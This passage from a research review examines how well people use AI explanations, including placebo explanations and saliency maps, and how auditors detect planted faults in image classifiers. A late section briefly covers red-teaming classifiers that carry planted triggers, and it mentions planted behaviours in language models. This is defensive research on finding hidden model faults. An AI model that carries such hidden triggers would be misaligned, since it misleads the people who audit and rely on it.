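The placebo also seemed to affect people's choices. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The four in the placebo group said they wanted the best result and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than the mother's taste.

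With ten people in each group, a gap of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and Eiband and colleagues present their results as descriptive only. Their placebo also promised people the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group without explanations never saw this promise, which alone may have persuaded people to choose the salad. The ratings are harder to dismiss because they agree with the much larger pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, whose participants were as satisfied with placebos as with real explanations.

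### Why false explanations raise trust in some studies and lower it in others

Baer and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations could reduce trust. The results may differ because some readers can check an explanation against what they already know and so distrust a false one, while readers who can't check it find it reassuring.

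Several results fit this idea. Eiband and colleagues' participants couldn't check how the app worked, and they trusted it more when it gave empty reasons. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), where trust also rose, used tasks on which people can hardly judge whether the system is right. By contrast, anyone can see what is in an ordinary photograph, and in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People also accept errors more readily in unfamiliar material. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people who didn't know the Indian script Kannada tended to accept an AI's misreadings of its digits as correct.

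The bird experiment is a closer test because it used the same AI and the same task for both kinds of explanation. A non-expert may not know whether a warbler has a grey head, but can see that three photographs show three different birds. When non-experts had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, mismatched photographs made them 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer than matching ones did. The difference between incorrect and correct sentences was only three points and not significant. The comparison is imperfect because photographs and sentences differ in other ways, and Morrison and colleagues didn't set out to compare them.

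Other results conflict with the idea that knowledge protects readers. The bird experts abandoned correct identifications because of three matching photographs. In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people correct advice on logic puzzles along with misleading explanations. The explanations influenced the participants, even though people can check the reasoning in a logic puzzle without any special knowledge. The participants who classified buildings could open a correct description of each style at any time, but those given false explanations still wrote poorer descriptions than those who had seen only the AI's answers.

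Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found an exception in the other direction. Their participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer participants followed the AI when its explanations were plausible but unfaithful than when it gave no explanation. A claim about why a song won is hard to check, but most people have an opinion about a song, and these participants tended to follow their own intuition.

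The studies conflict partly because they used different comparisons. Eiband and colleagues compared an empty explanation with none, while Nourani and colleagues compared meaningless explanations with meaningful ones. A poor explanation could produce more trust than no explanation but less than a good one. Average trust ratings in the building experiment followed this order, at 44.7% with the AI's answer only, 47.1% with incorrect explanations and 48.8% with correct ones. But these differences are too small to be conclusive, and the Eurovision result contradicts the pattern.

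The ability to check therefore explains part of the difference, but readers mostly check an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it makes sense to them, rather than its faithfulness. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked people to highlight which words in a text explained an AI's answer to a question. These highlights contained no information about how the AI had worked. Another 136 people judged the AI's answers using either these highlights or machine explanations, including Integrated Gradients heatmaps.

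Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine-made heatmaps. Those who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with the explanations, tended to do worse at the task, partly because the AI was wrong half the time and being suspicious of it helped. The Integrated Gradients maps got the lowest ratings. The people who used them had the highest scores, but the scores didn't differ significantly between groups. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers judge a heatmap by whether it matches their own sense of what is relevant.

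An auditor who reads this way will catch false explanations only when they look odd. To catch the others, she has to test the model itself, for instance by swapping postcodes in the input to see whether the output changes. The experiments with curves, birds, buildings, Airbnb prices and diets didn't let readers test the model, so they can't show how many false explanations auditors would catch if they could test it.

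## Experiments on predicting a model's output from saliency maps

When researchers plant errors in an explanation, they know what a reader should reject. Nobody knows this for the maps that Grad-CAM or LIME produce for a real network, but researchers can still compare these tools by having people study a model's maps and then predict its output for new images. A low score can result from a flawed map or from a reader's mistake, and only some of the studies help distinguish between the two.

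### An early test with cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an early test of this kind with 64 people from technical backgrounds. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether an image classifier would report a particular animal, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. They first studied 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results. It had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and reported one that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

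Participants who saw saliency maps predicted the model's output correctly for 60.7% of photographs, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). This gain of 5.6 percentage points is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Given how much individuals varied, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

The paper gives accuracy on the classifier's errors both for everyone together and, apparently, for the groups with maps. The missing figures follow by subtraction, and the totals agree:

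| What the classifier did | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 79% | 80% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | 30% | 44% |

The maps improved predictions almost entirely on photographs the classifier got wrong, especially those where it missed an animal. Participants predicted its successes equally well with and without maps, so the maps didn't just make them more suspicious. But even with maps, they foresaw fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than chance. Across all groups, participants expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, although it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to compare types of result, and it included only four photographs of each type of error.

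Missed animals are hard to predict partly because a map shows the evidence for an animal, so it is nearly blank when the classifier finds little. A map also can't highlight brightness or contrast, which belong to the whole picture. When participants listed what the classifier was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map could highlight, such as legs or tails, compared with 55% for those without maps. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. If a classifier misses cats in dark photographs, maps may therefore draw an auditor's attention away from the cause.

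### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the same basic task on a much larger scale. They collected data from 1,150 online workers and based their main analyses on 723 who passed the screening. Each participant saw only one dataset and one type of map, which avoids the practice effects in Hase and Bansal's design. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times and could look back at earlier examples during the tests.

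The three datasets represent different reasons for wanting an explanation. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass, not by the animal. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges but not in overall shape. The third often confused two species of fox, and half of its answers that participants saw were wrong.

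Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods. They include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how far the model's score falls. A placebo group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, which don't depend on the model at all. These are average accuracies over the three tests, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no map:

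| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by a third on huskies and wolves, which is strong evidence that lay readers can learn something true about a model from a saliency map. The placebo results show that the extra attention people pay to an annotated picture doesn't explain the gain. But the ranking of the methods changed between datasets. The plain gradient was the least useful of the six for wolves and one of the best for leaves. For foxes, no method helped significantly, and people with Grad-CAM maps scored six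 points lower than people with no maps.

The paper also argues that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the placebo lowered accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since the placebo group was three to four points less accurate than the group with no explanation on two datasets and slightly more accurate on the third.

### Where the model looked and what it saw there

The maps might have failed on foxes because they were unfaithful. To check, Colin and colleagues tested each method with a standard measure called deletion, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score for its answer falls. A fast fall counts as a sign of faithfulness. The methods did no worse by this measure on foxes than on the other two datasets, where some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

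Differences in deletion scores between real methods may be a poor guide to what readers will learn. One reason is that deletion favours methods that blank out pixels in the same way as the measure does. A deeper reason is that deletion tests whether the marked pixels mattered in one image, while a reader has to work out a rule that applies to the next image. Faithfulness still matters, since people's predictions got worse when Baer and colleagues directly lowered the correctness of their maps.

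Colin and colleagues also considered whether the fox maps were too complicated, using compressed file size as a rough measure, but this didn't explain the failure either. They prefer the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not which feature of that part did. If the map of a fox covers the ears, the model may have responded to their shape, size, colour or fur. These lead to different predictions for the next fox, but the map is the same for all of them. With the wolves, a map that highlights everything except the animal leaves far fewer possibilities, and a few examples are enough to see that the background is snow.

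To test this idea, the researchers used software to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very similar with every method. Three datasets are too few to rule out other explanations. For instance, the model's confusion between two similar species may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

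Some newer tools try to supply information that heatmaps leave out. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) splits a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts, and shows image fragments that strongly activate each one. In its example, a network labels an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts look like dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling. An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain the label. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes an ox that a network mistook for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the network's score for "dalmatian", and a heatmap highlighting the ox would not reveal this.

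In the test designed by Colin and colleagues, CRAFT brought significant improvements in two of the three scenarios, so concepts help but aren't a complete solution. They also add a new way to misread an explanation, because the tool supplies only image fragments and a person has to decide that they show ski trousers and not, say, anything padded and white.

### When the output is enough

People can also learn about a model from its answers alone. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more when they also see saliency maps. The model in the study draws boxes around vehicles in driving scenes. The 68 participants predicted which vehicles it would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They also judged whether its answer would change if noise covered part of a vehicle. They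 then studied 32 scenes with the model's successes and errors marked, half of them with saliency maps as well, and repeated both tasks on new scenes.

Both groups got better at predicting the model's false detections and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, and the saliency maps made no significant difference to either improvement. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the model would miss, although missing a vehicle is probably the most dangerous error in a self-driving car. Participants stopped assuming that the model performed as they did, but they didn't become more accurate at judging its overall performance.

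Qi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes to find out why the saliency maps didn't help them predict the model's output. Participants already looked at the parts of the scene that affected the output. In a deletion test, a map made from their gaze was about as faithful as the saliency map. This explanation is plausible for a model that detects cars from the cars themselves, but it doesn't justify skipping the maps when a model may rely on something people wouldn't look at, such as a shadow on the road.

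The improvement in predicting false detections is also less certain than it seems. After training, participants marked more objects as likely false detections, and the accuracy measure counted only how many of the actual false detections they caught. Some of the improvement may therefore come from guessing more freely, and some may come from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's test.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied a different task, in which people work with a model. Their 320 lay participants saw an image with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or a similar tool. Others saw a placebo heatmap that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, or the three most similar training images with that label.

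For everyday images, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the model's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. All three kinds of heatmap, including the placebo, beat the rule by six to eight points. The placebo was about as good as the real maps, so the benefit can't have depended on information about the model.

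For breeds of dog, which most participants didn't know well, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw heatmaps or only the confidence did worse, with scores as low as 76.5%. Those who saw similar training images did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog's body without singling out a telling feature. But on a harder set of dog pictures, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, people who saw similar images scored 57.2%, compared with 61.7% for people who saw only the confidence.

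Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the everyday-image test. The six shown similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five shown Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. The paper calls this difference significant, but a standard test on the published averages and spreads suggests that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The task is also only indirectly relevant to auditors, because someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject a wrong label without forming any belief about how the model works.

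### Three ways to choose the best map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation using users' opinions, users' performance and mathematical metrics. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each read an introduction to one type of map and had to pass a short comprehension test. For each of 12 image classes, they then studied three images with maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

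| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Users' satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. With Grad-CAM, users gave the best estimates of accuracy and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than with LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, and Kares and colleagues had expected in their preregistration that it would do best with users too.

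Readers' confidence was again a poor guide to their accuracy. After the introduction and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but they then got more than a third of their predictions wrong. The study had no group without maps, so the three methods can be ranked against each other, but there is no evidence that any of them helped. The ranking may also partly reflect how the maps were displayed. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's lay over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it.

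Kares and colleagues tentatively suggest Guided Backpropagation for regulatory audits, because faithfulness matters most there. That would be risky, because the method failed the original sanity checks and none of the seven metrics tests for that failure. It did pass at least one later version of the checks.

The metrics also did not reliably predict which classes people would judge well. Of 21 associations between a metric and participants' accuracy, 12 were significant, and in seven of these, better metric scores went with worse estimates. All of these associations depend on the same 12 classes, so a few unusually easy or hard classes could have produced many of them.

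### Readers who knew machine learning

Most participants in these studies were lay people or had a general technical education. Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning, which makes their study especially relevant to auditors. Participants chose the better of two train-and-bus detectors and also predicted whether blurring a large part of an image would change a detector's answer. Some saw saliency maps only with the 32 training examples, and others also saw them during the test.

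| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 63.1% ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 54.2% ± 11.6 |
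| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

None of these groups differed significantly from the group without maps. The oracle results are the most surprising because, in the choice between models, participants could always find the right answer for a single image by comparing the two maps. Each map highlighted a vehicle if its model had reported a train or bus, and some other object if it had not. If the models agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. Participants had to work out this code from the examples. Anyone who did so, and guessed on the three general questions about which model to install, would have scored about 90% when the test included maps. The group averaged 75.6%, so most participants probably didn't work it out. An auditor who had learned the code beforehand might have done much better.

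The study is too small to show that maps don't help. After one exclusion, it had 42 people in seven groups, about six in each. Given the published margins, the oracle's effect on choosing a model could be anywhere from a loss of five points to a gain of 21, and Grad-CAM maps in the test could produce a gain of up to about 13 points. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the margins match those calculated by treating each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 different people. The study is evidence against very large gains, but not against moderate ones that would still be useful to an auditor.

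Participants' written descriptions of the models suggest more clearly that the maps did harm. When the detector had found no train or bus, blurring the image didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. If maps had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time, though this is one of several comparisons. One person with Grad-CAM maps wrote that the detector "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". People who had maps during the test mostly described reading each map separately, while people who had them only with the examples more often compared similar cases. This is a reason for auditors to look for simple patterns in a model's answers before opening the maps.

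The oracle seemed to help people describe the two models they had to choose between. Five of the 12 people who had it noticed that one model reacted to cars, compared with one of six people without maps and three of 24 with ordinary maps. These numbers are too small to establish that the oracle helped.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without them. Of these 47, 55% reported at least one benefit, 30% at least one harm and 70% at least one result of no effect, and many reported more than one of these. No study in which people predicted a model's output found consistent benefits. The evidence was more favourable when people looked for faults. Adding up results this way can mislead, because only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, and a study with six people per group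 can easily miss a real effect.

To show that maps make no useful difference, researchers would have to specify the smallest useful gain beforehand and then collect enough data to rule it out. In the experiments with foxes, driving scenes and trains, the researchers report only that they found no significant difference. If a map had no effect and people varied as much as they did in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, a test would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five points.

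## Experiments on finding hidden faults in image classifiers

Müller's review found more favourable evidence for saliency maps when people looked for faults, as auditors do. Researchers usually study this by planting a fault in an image classifier.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault: a spurious background, wrong labels in the training data, weights replaced with random numbers, and test images of a kind the model had never learned to classify.

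For the first fault, they trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they then gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animals, it still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

Next, they compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. They used an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random noise scores almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

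All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a looser reference, which was each method's own map of the empty background with the animal's area blanked out. This result is weaker evidence because a method that ignored the model and only traced edges could also score well. The background has the same edges with or without the animal. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the original sanity checks, scored 0.82.

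To find out whether readers could use such maps, the researchers recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They judged a different model, which sorted dogs into ten breeds. In the version with spurious backgrounds, every Chihuahua had appeared against a blue sky during training, every Great Pyrenees against snow, and so on. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time with the model's labels and maps. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. These are the average ratings:

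| Map | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, participants tended to reject the faulty model, though some would still have sold it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. For all three kinds of map, most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many therefore noticed something odd but didn't treat it as a reason to reject the model.

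Participants had no such trouble with a model trained on random labels, or with one whose last layer the researchers had scrambled. They firmly rejected both, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. The labels were little help with the spurious backgrounds, which is the kind of case where an auditor most needs the maps. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so the model could get the breed right by relying on the background.

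The study had no group that judged the models without maps. Participants could see the pasted backgrounds in the photographs, so the maps may not be the only reason for the lower ratings. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that most people know something about dogs, and that they might rely less on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

### Checking for a known fault and discovering an unknown one

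Every picture in the bird and dog test contained the fault, but a real auditor may have no picture that contains it and may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and sorted dogs into breeds.

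The researchers added one of three signals to a single class in the training data: a hospital's tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model f had learned to rely on the tag, they took X-rays that it placed in other classes, added the tag and counted how often it switched:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl[f(x\text{ with tag})=\text{pre-puberty}\;\big|\;f(x)\neq\text{pre-puberty}\bigr]$$

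They called a model faulty if this score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. They then used the similarity index to make several comparisons between maps. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | A high score means | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, with an ideal map of the tag alone | The map shows a known fault | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
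| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the same ideal map | The map raises a false alarm | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an X-ray without a tag | The map gives no hint of an unknown fault | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model did not. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the sound model's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). A highlighted hospital tag therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence that the model uses it. The overlap scores from 2020 lack a comparison with a sound model, so they may also make the maps look more useful than they are.

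The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown fault. But on their own scale, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two models, even without a tag in the picture. I doubt this would help an auditor much, because she has only one of the two models and no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. Two sound models might also produce maps that differ this much.

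The maps failed to reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Across the three tasks, the faulty models' maps scored between 0.13 and 0.35 when compared with the ideal map.

The study also covered two other kinds of tool. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied the tag as a concept, TCAV revealed the faulty model's reliance on it and did not wrongly flag the sound model. When they supplied only the regions of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist, the results for the two models did not differ significantly. The other tool ranks the training images by their influence on the model's result for a chosen image. If the auditor chooses an X-ray with a tag, more tagged X-rays rank at the top, but she has to think of choosing one first.

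These tools can therefore help an auditor confirm a suspicion, but she has to come up with it herself. Once she suspects the tag, she can test it more simply by adding it to other X-rays and seeing whether the labels change. The researchers used this same test to establish which models were faulty.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which the auditor starts from a mistake and doesn't need to suspect a particular fault beforehand. A model has learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training photographs, and it mistakes a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM can't reveal the cause, because the misclassified photograph contains no patch. A method that traces the error back to the training data finds an influential photograph of a sheep and highlights the patch in it. The patch is very conspicuous, though, and the example doesn't show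 how often auditors would recognise a subtler fault.

### Two hundred readers, half of them warned

The 2022 study also tested readers, using dog breeds again instead of X-rays. Of the 200 participants, about half had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The researchers assigned people at random to two groups and told only one of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's labels. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. These are the median ratings:

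| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it. A TCAV chart lists the concepts tested, so if the researchers include the planted signal, they have already done part of the auditor's work.

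"Ineffective" may be slightly too strong. Without a warning, people who saw any of the three explanations rated the faulty model significantly lower than people who saw only labels. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating for the sound model stayed at 4, so these readers may have noticed signs of the fault. With training images, the median for the sound model fell too, which looks more like general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to distinguish the two, and ratings don't give a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Even if the explanations did help, the typical unwarned reader was still undecided about a model that she should have rejected.

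The warning alone did not help. People who received it but saw only labels gave the sound model a median rating of 3 and the faulty one a median rating of 4.

### Judging one feature at a time

A saliency map combines everything that influenced an output into a single picture. People have done better when researchers separated a model's features and asked about each one.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, worked with classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a typical network of this kind, the last layer scores each class by weighting and adding up 2,048 features that the earlier layers compute. Nobody can inspect that many features for every class, so the researchers fitted a new last layer that uses far fewer. In its simplest form, the method chooses the weights β that minimise

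$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

X holds the features of N images, y the target values and β₀ a constant. The first term measures the prediction error. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The last part of this penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. The new layer needs only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy falls only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

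The new layer also makes a short list of features less misleading, because the ten features with the largest weights for each class account for nearly all of its accuracy. When only those ten can be used, accuracy is still 69.8% with the new layer, but drops to 58.5% in the original network.

To test this, the researchers showed each online worker five features that a model used to recognise an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Workers were right 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing. General knowledge couldn't have helped them much, because they didn't know what the class was.

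The researchers looked for spurious features by showing workers photographs that strongly activated one feature, three from each of two classes, along with the class names. They asked whether the photographs shared a visual pattern, what it was, and whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. They used two classes because photographs of one class usually have many things in common, and only some of these activate the feature.

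Workers noticed, for example, that one feature for "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences and another for "snorkel" responded to water. Wong and colleagues then edited fences and water into other photographs, and the model with the new layer changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". The result is better evidence than the workers' agreement because the edits test the model directly.

The researchers also checked whether workers would agree that any suggested pattern was present. For photographs the model had misclassified, workers said the leading feature for the wrong answer was present 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

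A drawback of the new layer is that it creates a new model, whose faults may differ from those of the original. An example from text classification suggests that faults can carry over. Developers had adjusted a toxic-comment detector to stop it treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse version's features showed that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. When "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the sparse version passed 74% of them and the original adjusted model passed 62%. An auditor who finds a fault in a simplified model should repeat the test on the original.

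### What the Salient ImageNet workers had to decide

Singla and Feizi (2021) took a similar approach on a larger scale in *Salient ImageNet*. They started from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because people can recognise the features of such networks more easily. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the network's score.

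Online workers saw the five photographs that most strongly activated a feature, heatmaps marking where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to amplify it. They also saw a definition of the class and three typical photographs. They had to say whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, give a reason, and rate their confidence. Five workers answered each question, and the feature counted as spurious if at least three of them chose a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, including all five features for each of the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

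In a second round, workers checked whether a spurious feature's heatmaps highlighted the same thing across a larger set of 65 photographs. They compared the five photographs with the strongest response to the five with the weakest. For 95% of the features, a majority of workers saw the same thing in both groups.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the work to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). They found 630 spurious features among 5,000, affecting 357 classes. A similar check, covering 260 photographs per feature, succeeded for 96% of the features that belonged to the object but only 87% of the spurious ones. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers judged the new features for 10 cents a judgement.

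Singla and Feizi added light noise to the highlighted regions to test whether other models rely on these features, since the workers' answers don't show this. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy, and a user who knew only that figure would have had no reason to worry. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

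These are real successes, but the workers had a much easier job than the participants in the studies by Adebayo and colleagues. Software had already picked out the important features, so the workers didn't have to spot a fault among many other influences. They knew the class and only had to decide whether, say, water is part of a duck, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They didn't have to decide how much the feature mattered or whether the model was fit to use. With X-rays, even deciding whether a feature belongs to the class might require a radiologist.

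The workers' verdicts also had no known right answer. The second round tested whether the heatmaps were consistent, not whether the first vote was correct, so the study has no hit rate or false alarm rate to compare with other studies. Something outside the object can also be legitimate evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a flame, which isn't part of a matchstick but is a good sign that one is present.

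The method can miss faults too. Singla and Feizi warn that it may not work for signals a heatmap can't show, such as a person's gender or race. They also found more spurious features ranked fourth and fifth than at higher ranks, so an auditor who stops at five features per class will probably miss some.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses much the same question. Participants look at a model's concepts one at a time and mark those that don't focus on the right object. The instructions describe a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, so participants know from the start what kind of fault to look for.

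### Picking the fault from a list

Other tools generate new images to show what triggers a model's errors, so the auditor doesn't need a photograph that contains the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared nine of these tools on a classifier with 12 planted triggers. One trigger was a fork, which made the classifier more likely to label a picture "cicada". For each trigger, participants looked at the generated images and picked the cause from eight options. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the images from all nine together.

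Even the best single tools led to the right answer less than half the time on average. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, so the images clearly conveyed something true about the model. No tool worked well for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of wood grain. The combined images did best, though not by a significant margin.

Casper and colleagues also ran 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a trigger, and most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

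An auditor would probably do worse than these participants, who knew that a fault existed and had the answer in front of them. Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find. The same concern applies to tests in which researchers plant behaviours in language models.

### Letting software test its own suspicions

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 rely more on experiments with the model and less on a person looking at a map. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, writes code to test them and revises its confidence after each result. Its instructions include a sample conclusion that a dog classifier prefers white dogs. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines whether intervening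 on the regions that its maps mark as spurious changes a model's performance.

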